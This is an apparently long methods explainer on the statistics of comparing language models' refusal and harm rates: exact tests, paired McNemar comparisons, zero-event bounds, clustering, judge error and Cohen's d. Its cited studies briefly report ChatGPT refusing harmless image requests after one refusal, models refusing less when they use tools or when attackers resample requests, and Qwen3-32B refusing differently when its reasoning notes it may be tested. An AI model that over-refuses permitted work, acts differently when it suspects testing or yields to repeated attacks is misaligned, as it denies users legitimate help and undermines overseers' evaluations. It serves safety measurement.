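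If the successor refuses five of ten, the same calculation gives 2 × 252/15,504, or 0.033. So if the baseline refuses all ten prompts, the successor has to comply with at least five for the difference to be significant. Its true refusal rate would have to fall to about 42% to give an 80% chance of that result.

Fisher's test is conservative: it raises fewer false alarms than the stated 5%. With four compliant responses in total, no split is lopsided enough to be significant. Baas, Racah and colleagues explain in *Exact Statistical Tests Using Integer Programming* (2025) that the test limits false alarms separately for every possible total, which appeals to regulators but reduces power. The z-test's false-alarm rate can exceed 5%, especially in the version that does not pool the two rates. That version is equivalent to checking whether the ordinary confidence interval for the difference includes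 zero. If both models truly refuse 80% of prompts and each answers ten, the false-alarm rate is 0.8% for Fisher's test, 3.0% for the pooled z-test and 9.1% for the unpooled one.

The tests can also lead to different conclusions with 100 prompts per arm. The gap between 90 and 80 refusals narrowly reaches significance under the z-test (p = 0.048) but not under Fisher's test (p = 0.073).

Other exact tests lose less power. Boschloo's test uses Fisher's p-value only to rank results. For each refusal rate that the two models might share, it adds up the probabilities of all results ranked at least as extreme as the observed one, then reports the largest sum. For ten refusals against six, that gives 0.042. No test is the most powerful against every possible pair of rates. Baas and colleagues use an optimiser to choose which pairs of counts are significant, maximising average power while keeping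 the false-alarm rate within the limit.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison for small samples. With separate uniform priors, ten refusals against six give a 98.2% probability that the successor's true refusal rate is lower. These priors treat the two models as unrelated, which is hard to defend when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

The same twenty responses are significant under Boschloo's test and the z-test but not under Fisher's, which is another reason to choose the test in advance.

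### A published comparison with an empty cell

DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, studied a form of over-refusal in ChatGPT's web interface. In 30 sessions, he uploaded a copyrighted photo and asked ChatGPT to remove its watermark. After ChatGPT refused, he asked for four harmless images, such as a coffee cup on a table. Ten control sessions contained only the same four image requests. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests that followed a watermark refusal and 0 of the 40 in the control sessions.

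The ordinary standard error for the control arm is zero. DeVilling therefore used Fisher's test, which gave p < 0.0001, and a Clopper-Pearson interval, which put the control refusal rate between 0% and 8.8%.

Both calculations treat the four requests in a session as independent, although the paper reports that a refusal carries over to later requests. Counting sessions instead is safer. All 30 watermark sessions contained at least one refused image request, and none of the ten control sessions did. Fisher's p-value for that split is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose 10 sessions from 40, or about one in 850 million, so ten controls were enough to establish a difference this large. The control rate is much less certain. Zero refusals in ten sessions are compatible with refusals in up to 31% of such sessions, so the data don't show that refusals almost never occur in ordinary sessions.

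### Why an extra prompt can reduce power

To find the power of an exact test, we list every possible pair of counts, mark the pairs that would be significant, and add up their probabilities under the assumed true rates. With ten prompts per arm, there are 121 pairs. Unlike the normal-curve formula, this calculation does not always give more power for more prompts.

Suppose an original model always refuses and its successor refuses 80% of the time. With 24 prompts per arm, Fisher's test is significant at the 5% level if the successor complies five times and the original never does (p = 0.0496), and the power is 54%. With 25 prompts per arm, the same counts give p = 0.0502, so the successor has to comply six times for a significant result, and the power drops to 38%.

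SAS illustrates the general pattern with a one-sided test of whether an airline has cut its late arrivals from 30% to 20%. With 119 flights, 27 or fewer late arrivals count as significant, and the power is 80.4%. With 122 flights the cut-off is still 27, which is stricter for a larger sample, so the actual false-alarm rate falls from 4.8% to 3.3% and the power falls to 76.2%. At 123 flights the cut-off rises to 28 and the power rises to 81.2%. Power therefore follows an upward-sloping sawtooth as the number of flights increases, and it stays above 80% only from 130 flights on.

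Exact power rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the sample size increases, so anyone planning a small test should compute it over a range of sizes rather than at one. These swings shrink as the counts grow.

### What zero harmful responses rule out

A tester who sees no harmful responses can still put an upper bound on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of no harmful response in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

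(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of n independent responses is harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harmful response rate p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n = 100 the bound is 2.95%, and any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n.

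Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero in a sample of more than 30 patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which stressed that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

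The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives a higher upper bound for the same data, 3.6% instead of 2.95%. It uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 because half of the 5% error goes to the lower end, even though that end is always 0% when there are zero events. The one-sided bound is appropriate when the only question is how high the rate could be. A report should state which bound it uses.

To show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts without a harmful response. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. A rate just below 0.1% could still produce nearly 1,000 harmful responses per million similar requests.

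### Detecting the removal of a rare behaviour

Suppose a model gives harmful help on a small share p of prompts, and a developer hopes new training has removed the behaviour completely. How many prompts would it take to confirm the improvement by comparing the model before and after training?

If the new rate is zero, only the original model's count varies, and the variance of the difference is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the true difference, p, equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

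n ≈ 7.85 × (1 − p)/p

per arm, where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. The full sample-size formula gives nearly the same numbers. Since no improvement can be larger than complete removal, these are minimum sizes for detecting any improvement with 80% power. (A later section shows that at such low baselines even complete removal is a small effect on the scale of Cohen's d.)

| Original harm rate | Prompts per arm, formula | Prompts per arm, Fisher's test | Prompts for the new model alone, if the original rate is known |
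|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 150 | 157 | 59 |
| 1% | about 780 | about 790 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 7,800 | about 7,900 | 2,995 |

With 25 or more prompts per arm, if one model gives no harmful responses, the original model must give at least six for Fisher's test to find a significant difference. For an 80% chance of six or more, the expected number must be about 7.9, which takes 7.9/p prompts. The pooled z-test reaches significance with four against none, so 5.5/p prompts are enough, fewer than the standard formula for that test gives. The normal approximation is unreliable at counts this small.

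The last column applies when earlier testing has measured the original rate precisely. The developer then only has to show that the new model's rate is lower, and the zero-event bound does that with well under half as many prompts, all run on the new model. If the removal was complete, only scoring errors can make the test fail.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Using the zero-event bound to show that a harm rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses, none of them harmful. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 present methods meant to use fewer responses, but each relies on assumptions that simple counting does not require.

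One approach is to make harmful outputs more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much a single answer per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer.

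To estimate such rates from few samples, they used importance sampling. They shifted the model's internal activations so that it complied more readily, then sampled answers from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write as the original counts as a thousandth of an event. This produced estimates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

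This method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, 500 samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also applies only to a particular prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without adversarial intent, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

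Another approach extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, estimates the probability of harmful output for each test prompt, fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extends it. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts from a test of 900 fell within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts and that the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model violate the first assumption. The second is hard to check with ten points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts the test set contains.

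Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, consider an attacker who tries the same request many times. They use 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error is 1.66 according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The prediction assumes that attempts are independent and that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution across requests. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so the model implies that every request eventually succeeds. If some requests are impossible to break, extrapolating to very large numbers of attempts will overstate the risk.

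Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on risk that has no sampling error and requires no distributional assumptions. For one fixed prompt, they search the possible continuations for harmful ones and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, however poorly the search performs. The method needs access to the model's internals and a judge whose verdict on a partial answer still holds however the answer continues. A high lower bound can prove that the model is unsafe on that prompt, but a low one may only mean that the search missed harmful continuations. For an upper bound, they therefore still use Clopper-Pearson with a large number of samples.

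## How do shared prompts, repeated samples and judge errors change what can be detected?

The formulas so far assume that each model gets its own prompts, that responses are independent and that every label is correct. Real safety evaluations usually violate all three assumptions. Using the same prompts for every model makes a comparison more precise than the formulas imply. Sampling repeated answers to one prompt, or writing several prompts from one template, makes it less precise than the same number of independent responses would. A judge that mislabels some responses can hide a real difference or create a false one.

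### Giving both models the same prompts

Suppose the original model and its fine-tuned successor receive the same 100 harmful prompts and again refuse 90 and 84 of them, respectively. Each prompt now has a pair of outcomes, and a 2×2 table counts the four possible pairs.

| | Successor refuses | Successor complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 82 | 8 |
| Original complies | 2 | 8 |

The models agree on 90 prompts. The other ten are discordant pairs, or flips. Only the original refused eight of them and only the successor refused the other two, which accounts for the whole 6-point gap.

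McNemar's test uses only the flips. If the two models have the same underlying refusal rate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so the lost refusals behave like heads in a series of coin tosses. Ten tosses give eight or more heads 5.5% of the time. Doubling that to allow for a gap in either direction gives an exact p-value of 0.11. With b refusals lost and c gained, and more than about 25 flips, a normal approximation is good enough:

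z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The two refusal rates do not determine the result. Rates of 90% and 84% can come from few flips or many:

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Standard error of the difference | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2.4 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 points | 0.11 |
| 14 | 8 | 4.7 points | 0.29 |

The last row is roughly what we would see if the two models' answers to a prompt were independent. Its standard error is the same as with separate sets of prompts, so sharing prompts doesn't help in that case. Readers can't tell which row applies if a paper reports only the two rates.

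Fewer than six flips can never be significant at the 5% level in the exact two-sided test. Five flips in the same direction give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. This holds for any number of prompts, so if a successor loses five refusals and gains none, the result is not significant with 100 prompts or with 10,000.

### The minimum detectable effect for pairs

To find the MDE, score each prompt +1 if the successor lost a refusal, −1 if it gained one and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the difference between the rates, d. The average squared score is the share of prompts that flipped, the discordant share, which we can call ψ. The variance of one score is therefore ψ − d², and the standard error of the difference is √((ψ − d²)/n). Because d² is usually small beside ψ, we can drop it and multiply by 2.80 as before:

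MDE ≈ 2.80 × √(ψ/n)

With 100 shared prompts, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is 8.9 percentage points if 10% of prompts flip and 12.5 points if 20% do. The table compares these values with the MDE for separate prompts from the earlier section.

| Prompts | 5% flip | 10% flip | 20% flip | 30% flip | Separate prompts, fall from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | 17.7 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
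| 100 | – | 8.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

A dash means the test would have less than 80% power even if every flip went the same way. That happens when we expect fewer than about eight flips, because the test needs at least six and the actual number varies. Just above that limit, a change as large as the MDE requires nearly all flips to go the same way. With 100 prompts and 10% flipping, for example, an 8.9-point fall means about 19 of every 20 flips are lost refusals.

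With ten flips expected, using shared prompts raises the developer's power to detect the 6-point drop from 24% to 47% by the normal approximation. The exact test has 36% power. Either way, the developer would miss the drop more than half the time.

The discordant share is hard to know before the test, but Wang (2025) provides a rough guide in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. For a refusal rate near 90%, this suggests that the two models will get different results on about 9% of prompts. It also suggests that using the same prompts for both models typically reduces variance as much as doubling the number of prompts, since separate prompts give a variance of about 2p(1 − p).

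### Flip counts in published safety studies

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested whether models that read images refuse less often when they can use tools such as zooming and text recognition. Eleven models received the same harmful requests from three benchmarks, with and without tools. In all 33 comparisons, the models lost more refusals than they gained with tools, with McNemar p-values below 0.05.

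Claude Opus 4.6 lost 171 refusals and gained 60 on the 2,241 requests in the VLSBench benchmark. The net loss of 111 is a 5-point rise in failures to refuse, with a standard error of 0.67 points. The standard error would have been 0.94 points with separate sets of requests, so the reduction matches Wang's rule. The rule is only a starting point, though. The discordant share (the share of requests whose outcome changed) ranges from 8% to 43% across the 33 comparisons, and the highest value, for GLM-5V-Turbo, is nearly twice what p(1 − p) predicts.

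Flip counts also let a reader check a paper's arithmetic, because the net number of flips divided by the number of prompts must equal the difference between the rates. The two match for Claude Opus 4.6 on VLSBench. For Qwen3-VL on the same benchmark, the reported failure rate rises by 16.0 points, from 34.4% to 50.4%, but the flip counts of 324 and 224 imply a rise of only 4.5 points. For GPT-5.4, the reported rates imply a rise of 0.8 points and the flips imply 2.7. The GPT-5.4 discrepancy could change a conclusion, because a rise of 0.8 points is a net loss of about 18 refusals, which would be only one standard error from zero if about 340 responses flipped. The general pattern is safer, since the failure rate rose in every comparison, whether calculated from the reported rates or the flips.

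*Biases in the Blind Spot* pairs two versions of the same job, loan or university application that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender. Its power table assumes that the two decisions differ in 20% of pairs, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.9 percentage points for 200 pairs and 3.1 for 1,600. At a significance level of 0.001, close to what the study's correction for multiple tests required, these rise to 13.1 and 4.6. In the study itself, decisions differed in between 5% and 20% of pairs, so most comparisons could detect smaller effects than those in the table.

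The study then reports confidence intervals that ignore the pairing, although an interval should use the same pairs as the test it accompanies. All 52 of its detected biases passed McNemar's test, yet 17 of the intervals include zero. The paper takes the 35 that exclude zero as evidence that most of the effects are "not merely noise", but the other 17 include zero because the formula is wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 points more often when an application gave a minority ethnicity, with a reported interval of 2.7 to 9.3. The p-value and the 1,490 pairs imply about 150 flips, which give a narrower interval of about 4.4 to 7.6.

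The refusal test in *Qistas* uses pairs of legitimate requests that differ only in the social group they mention. A pair flips when the model refuses one request but not the other. If 30% of pairs flipped, the planned 30 pairs would yield about nine flips, and 80% power would require 91% of them to go the same way, a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two groups' refusal rates. With 50 pairs, there would be about 15 flips, and the required share would fall to 84%, a gap of about 20 points. Detecting a 3:1 imbalance takes about 30 flips, which 50 pairs would produce only if 60% of them flipped. *Qistas* therefore says the 50-pair set can detect only strong asymmetries.

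Small paired tests are suited to detecting large effects. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow an instruction when the person behind it has the authority to give it, and refuse when that person does not. Each of three attack families contains 45 scenarios, and an agent passes a scenario only if it gets both versions right. Telling the agents who wrote each document and what the user was allowed to do raised the average pass rate from 5.8% to 49%, a difference that is easy to detect with 45 scenarios. But on one family, some models did worse with both kinds of information than with the document's author alone, by up to 15.6 points. The largest drop is a net loss of seven scenarios, which would be statistically significant only if at most one scenario had changed from fail to pass.

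### Asking the same prompt again

A tester with only 100 prompts can still collect 1,000 responses by running each prompt ten times. How much the repetition helps depends on where the chance error comes from.

Let x be the probability that a model refuses a particular prompt. It might be 1 for a blunt request and 0.6 for a subtle one. Miller splits the variance of a score into the variance of x across prompts, and the variance of the answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. For a yes-or-no outcome the latter is the average of x(1 − x). The two parts add up to the familiar p(1 − p), because the average of x² appears once with each sign and cancels. With n prompts and K answers to each,

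variance of the rate = [Var(x) + average of x(1 − x)/K]/n

Increasing K, the number of answers per prompt, shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below Var(x)/n, the part that comes from which prompts were sampled.

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. A second answer per prompt cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The limit can be much tighter for refusals. A second answer adds nothing if a model always refuses 90% of the prompts and never refuses the rest, but it is as good as a new prompt if the model refuses every prompt 90% of the time. For the same number of responses, new prompts are therefore never worse than repeated ones, and repetition makes sense mainly when good prompts are scarce or expensive to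 write.

Repetition helps more when two models share the prompts. What matters then is not how much the refusal probability varies across prompts but how much the *change* in that probability varies. Miller calls the variance of the change ω². Writing σ² for the average variance within a prompt, the MDE is

MDE = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n)

With one answer per prompt from each model, the three terms add up to ψ − d², so this formula gives the MDE for McNemar's test. An unchanged model produces flips when we test it twice because its answers still vary, even though ω² is zero. Averaging more answers per prompt reduces only this variation.

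Miller's worked example for this formula contains an arithmetic slip, at least in the version dated November 2024. The two models each have Var(x) = 1/12 and their probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, so the covariance is 1/24. The variance of the change is then 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, but the paper gives 1/9. The corrected figures are slightly more favourable:

| Quantity in Miller's example | As published | Corrected |
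|---|---|---|
| Questions needed to detect 3 points, no variance within a question | 969 | 727 |
| MDE with 198 questions, one answer each | 13.2 points | 12.9 points |
| MDE with 198 questions, ten answers each | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |

Miller's advice that a new evaluation should contain at least 1,000 questions is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. That calculation assumes that the tester can read each probability directly from the model. With one sampled answer per question, detecting the same difference takes about 3,630 questions, so the advice is not too cautious for refusal tests.

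Wang measured the gain from averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for significance if we ignore the pairing and use one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging reduces that to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4. The corresponding MDEs are about 1.43 times as large. The methods help here because similar models have difficulty with the same problems but answer them inconsistently. The benefit may be much smaller in a refusal test on blunt harmful requests, since a model that nearly always refuses them has little inconsistency to average out.

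Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove this variation, even though doing so seems to need fewer samples. If the probability of a yes is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, zero temperature turns every probability above one-half into 1 and every other into 0. The variance across prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling the same prompts cannot reduce it. Zero temperature may also change the average rate, in which case the result would not describe the model as it will be deployed.

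Testers can also reduce repeated answers to a majority verdict. *Qistas* asks each item three times and counts a refusal if at least two answers refuse, which keeps the outcome at 0 or 1 so that McNemar's test still applies. However, the majority verdict loses information about partial changes. Suppose a model's refusal probability falls from 95% to 80% on every prompt. The majority refusal rate falls only from 99.3% to 89.6%, so a 15-point change appears as one of about 10 points. Averaging the three answers keeps the full 15 points, and the tester can then compare the averages with a paired t-test or a permutation test.

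### Counting responses that are not independent

A common mistake is to treat repeated answers as if they were new prompts. Suppose m responses each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent responses would give v/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size.

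If 50 prompts are each answered four times, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. The 200 responses then carry as much information as about 59 independent ones. Collecting 100 answers per prompt would raise that only to about 62, and no number of answers could raise it above 50/0.8 = 62.5. For repeated answers, ρ equals Var(x) divided by p(1 − p), so this ceiling is Miller's limit expressed as a number of independent responses.

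Ignoring the correlation between answers to the same prompt makes false alarms more common. If two equally safe models each answer their own set of 50 prompts four times, a test that treats the 200 responses per model as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √3.4 (about 1.84). It then finds a significant difference about 29% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses to each of 55 harmful prompts and measured how often the model Qwen3-32B refuses when its reasoning mentions that someone may be testing its safety limits. Pooling all 3,008 such responses gives a refusal rate of 79.8%, plus or minus 1.4 points. The paper's main comparison works prompt by prompt instead, and there the rate is about 75%, plus or minus 9 points. The rates differ because the pooled figure gives more weight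 to prompts that often trigger such reasoning. The second interval is about as wide as 90 independent responses would give. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that having so few prompts makes precise numbers hard to establish.

The same arithmetic applies when prompts resemble each other. Translations, paraphrases and questions about a shared passage form clusters, and a model's response to one member helps predict its responses to the others. Miller compared standard errors that allowed for clusters with naive ones that didn't, on three capability benchmarks. For MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,000. For RACE-H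 the ratio was only 1.10. The effect of clustering varies too much to guess, so a tester has to estimate it from the data.

When both models answer the same clusters, ρ is the correlation between *differences* within a cluster, which is usually smaller than the correlation between scores. Even a small correlation matters if the clusters are large. Chun and Elkins's study of emotional stories has about 812 comparisons for each of its nine basic cases, so a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 9.1. The 7,309 comparisons would provide about as much information as 800 independent ones, and the MDE would be about 6.6 points instead of 2.2.

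For planning, *Qistas* assumes two pairs of prompts per template with a correlation of 0.3. That gives a design effect of 1.3, so 100 pairs are worth about 77 independent ones. In the analysis, the simplest remedy is to average the responses within each cluster and treat each average as one observation. Another is a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this bootstrap to test whether fine-tuning has changed a model's attitude to self-interest and human oversight. The test set for each attitude has 30 questions in six paraphrases, which Kaplan counts as 30 units, not 180. On self-interest, the smallest detectable change ranged from 2.5 to 10.8 points, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. On a third test set, of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, the smallest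 detectable change ranged from 11 to 23 points.

### What an imperfect judge does to a difference

Everything so far assumes that the label on each response is correct. Two numbers describe how often it is. A judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other responses that it labels as something else. If the true refusal rate is p, the judge reports

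p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives the form in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

If the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both models, the last term cancels when we subtract one reported rate from the other:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

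Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a J of 0.85, so a fall in the true rate from 90% to 84% is measured as a fall from 86.5% to 81.4%, or 5.1 points. The errors also move both measured rates closer to 50%, where chance error is larger. With separate prompts for each model, detecting this fall takes about 810 prompts per model, compared with 492 for a perfect judge.

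If a judge's error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This reduces power but does not raise the rate of false alarms, since a true difference of zero stays zero. Kaplan argues that a judge need not be perfect to detect a change in a model, because blind spots and biases cancel if they are the same before and after. The constant false-positive term does cancel, but the multiplier J still shrinks the difference. In Kaplan's own check, the judge recognised 77% of harmful medical answers and made no errors on the correct ones, which gives a J of 0.77. A true rise of 10 points in harmful answers would then appear as 7.7 points.

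Solving the equation for p recovers an estimate of the true rate:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a human-labelled sample. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so measured accuracy is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above it. The correction removes this bias but cannot restore the lost power, because dividing by J enlarges the chance error in the same proportion as the difference. Estimating sensitivity and specificity also adds further error.

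### When the judge errs more on one model

A judge may recognise one model's refusals more easily than another's. Suppose a model and its fine-tuned successor both refuse 90% of harmful prompts, but the judge recognises 98% of the original's refusals and only 92% of the successor's, perhaps because fine-tuning made them less direct. If the judge's specificity is the same for both, the reported refusal rates differ by 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal.

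More prompts make this worse. With 100 separate prompts per model and a specificity of 90%, the false difference is significant in about 20% of two-proportion tests. With 1,000 prompts per model, it is significant in 94%. Adding prompts or sampling each prompt repeatedly makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias from judge errors.

A judge's J can depend on which model's answers it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The other judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's and 0.18 for Gemma's. On mathematics, the gaps were smaller and their intervals included zero.

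Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the judge's accuracy can then be harmful. In one biology comparison, it gave a confidently negative estimate when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before trusting a shared correction. Recognising a refusal is easier than marking a biology answer, so a refusal judge would probably have better values than these. It would still need a separate check for each model, and a later section describes a published safety comparison whose result was reversed by human labels.

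Such checks are often too small to be conclusive. If people label 100 true refusals from each model and the judge's sensitivity is about 95%, the difference between the two estimated sensitivities has a margin of error of about 6 points. The check could therefore miss a difference in sensitivity large enough to produce the false 5.4-point gap.

Takehi and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 97 of 100 responses. Those responses were spread across 11 models and three benchmarks, so they are weak evidence that the judge was equally accurate with and without tools. Among requests that a model refused in both settings, 52% of the refusals with tools opened with a description of the image, compared with about 19% without tools. If the judge sometimes missed a refusal that followed a long description, it would exaggerate the effect of tools. This could matter for the smallest average effects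 in the study, which are between 2 and 3 points, but hardly for the largest, which is nearly 13.

### Judges that change their minds

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this by having judges label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe under a written policy. When they repeated the identical request at temperature zero, the share of verdict pairs that disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

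They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to confirm that each rewrite kept its meaning. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its usual inconsistency, and more than 6% for two other judges. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no such excess, though 6.3% of its verdict pairs disagreed even when nothing changed.

Random inconsistency of this kind adds flips to a paired comparison. If 6.3% of verdicts differ between two scorings of the same responses, a comparison with 500 prompts has an MDE of at least 3.1 points, even for models that always answer identically. More prompts or repeated scoring can reduce that noise. Kaplan found that a second scoring of 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Kaplan concludes that more questions would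 improve precision more than a better judge. That conclusion applies only to noise, since a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong more often about one model than the other.

Changes to the wording of a judge's policy distort a comparison between models more than random inconsistency does when they coincide with a change of model. In Weng and colleagues' tests, adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and committee notes, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. If a developer scores a model and later scores its successor with an updated judge or a reworded policy, the change in scoring could look like a loss of safety. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original model's responses and rescoring both sets with the same judge and wording.

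Some tests don't need a judge. Siu and colleagues score an agent by whether it called the forbidden tool, which they can read directly from the log. But this method counts an agent that falsely claims to have sent an email as having refused to send it.

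## Why is Cohen's d limited on 0/1 outcomes?

A test can establish that two refusal rates differ without telling a reader whether the difference is large. Many papers answer that question with Cohen's d, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for comparing the means of two groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2)/standard deviation

Statisticians call the divisor the standardiser. Dividing by it helps when the units of a score mean little by themselves. A gain of 10 points on an unfamiliar reading test is hard to judge, but if pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5.

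Cohen labelled a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) quotes him describing a medium difference as "large enough to be visible to the naked eye". He cautioned that the labels are relative to the field and the research method, and recommended them only to researchers with no better basis for judging size. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, adds that a small effect need not have small practical implications and advises converting d back into raw units.

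The developer's model went from refusing 90% of harmful prompts to refusing 84%, which gives a d of 0.18. That is below the usual cutoff for a "small" effect, even though the share of harmful prompts the model helps with rose from 10% to 16%.

### The rates fix the standard deviation

The standard deviation of a 0/1 score is √(pq), where p is the rate and q is 1 − p. With equal arms, pooling averages the two variances, so

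d = (p₁ − p₂)/√((p₁q₁ + p₂q₂)/2)

*d_prop* (2025), a function in the R effect-size package MOTE, computes this version of d. For rates of 90% and 84%, the divisor is √((0.09 + 0.1344)/2) = 0.335, so d is 0.06/0.335 = 0.18.

On the reading test, the gain and the spread are separate facts. Better teaching could raise every pupil's score by 10 points and leave the spread at 20. A refusal rate has no separate spread, because anyone who knows the two rates can calculate both standard deviations. So d contains no information that the rates lack. It only puts their difference on another scale, which stretches by a different amount at each baseline:

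| Refusal rate | Harmful compliance | Fall in refusals | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% to 47% | 47% to 53% | 6 points | 0.12 |
| 90% to 84% | 10% to 16% | 6 points | 0.18 |
| 99% to 93% | 1% to 7% | 6 points | 0.31 |
| 100% to 94% | 0% to 6% | 6 points | 0.36 |

For the same percentage-point change, Cohen's d is larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. This is sensible, since a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 7% is more alarming than one from 47% to 53%. But the adjustment is too weak. A refusal rate of 99% has to fall to about 95.8%, which more than quadruples harmful compliance, before d reaches 0.2, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect.

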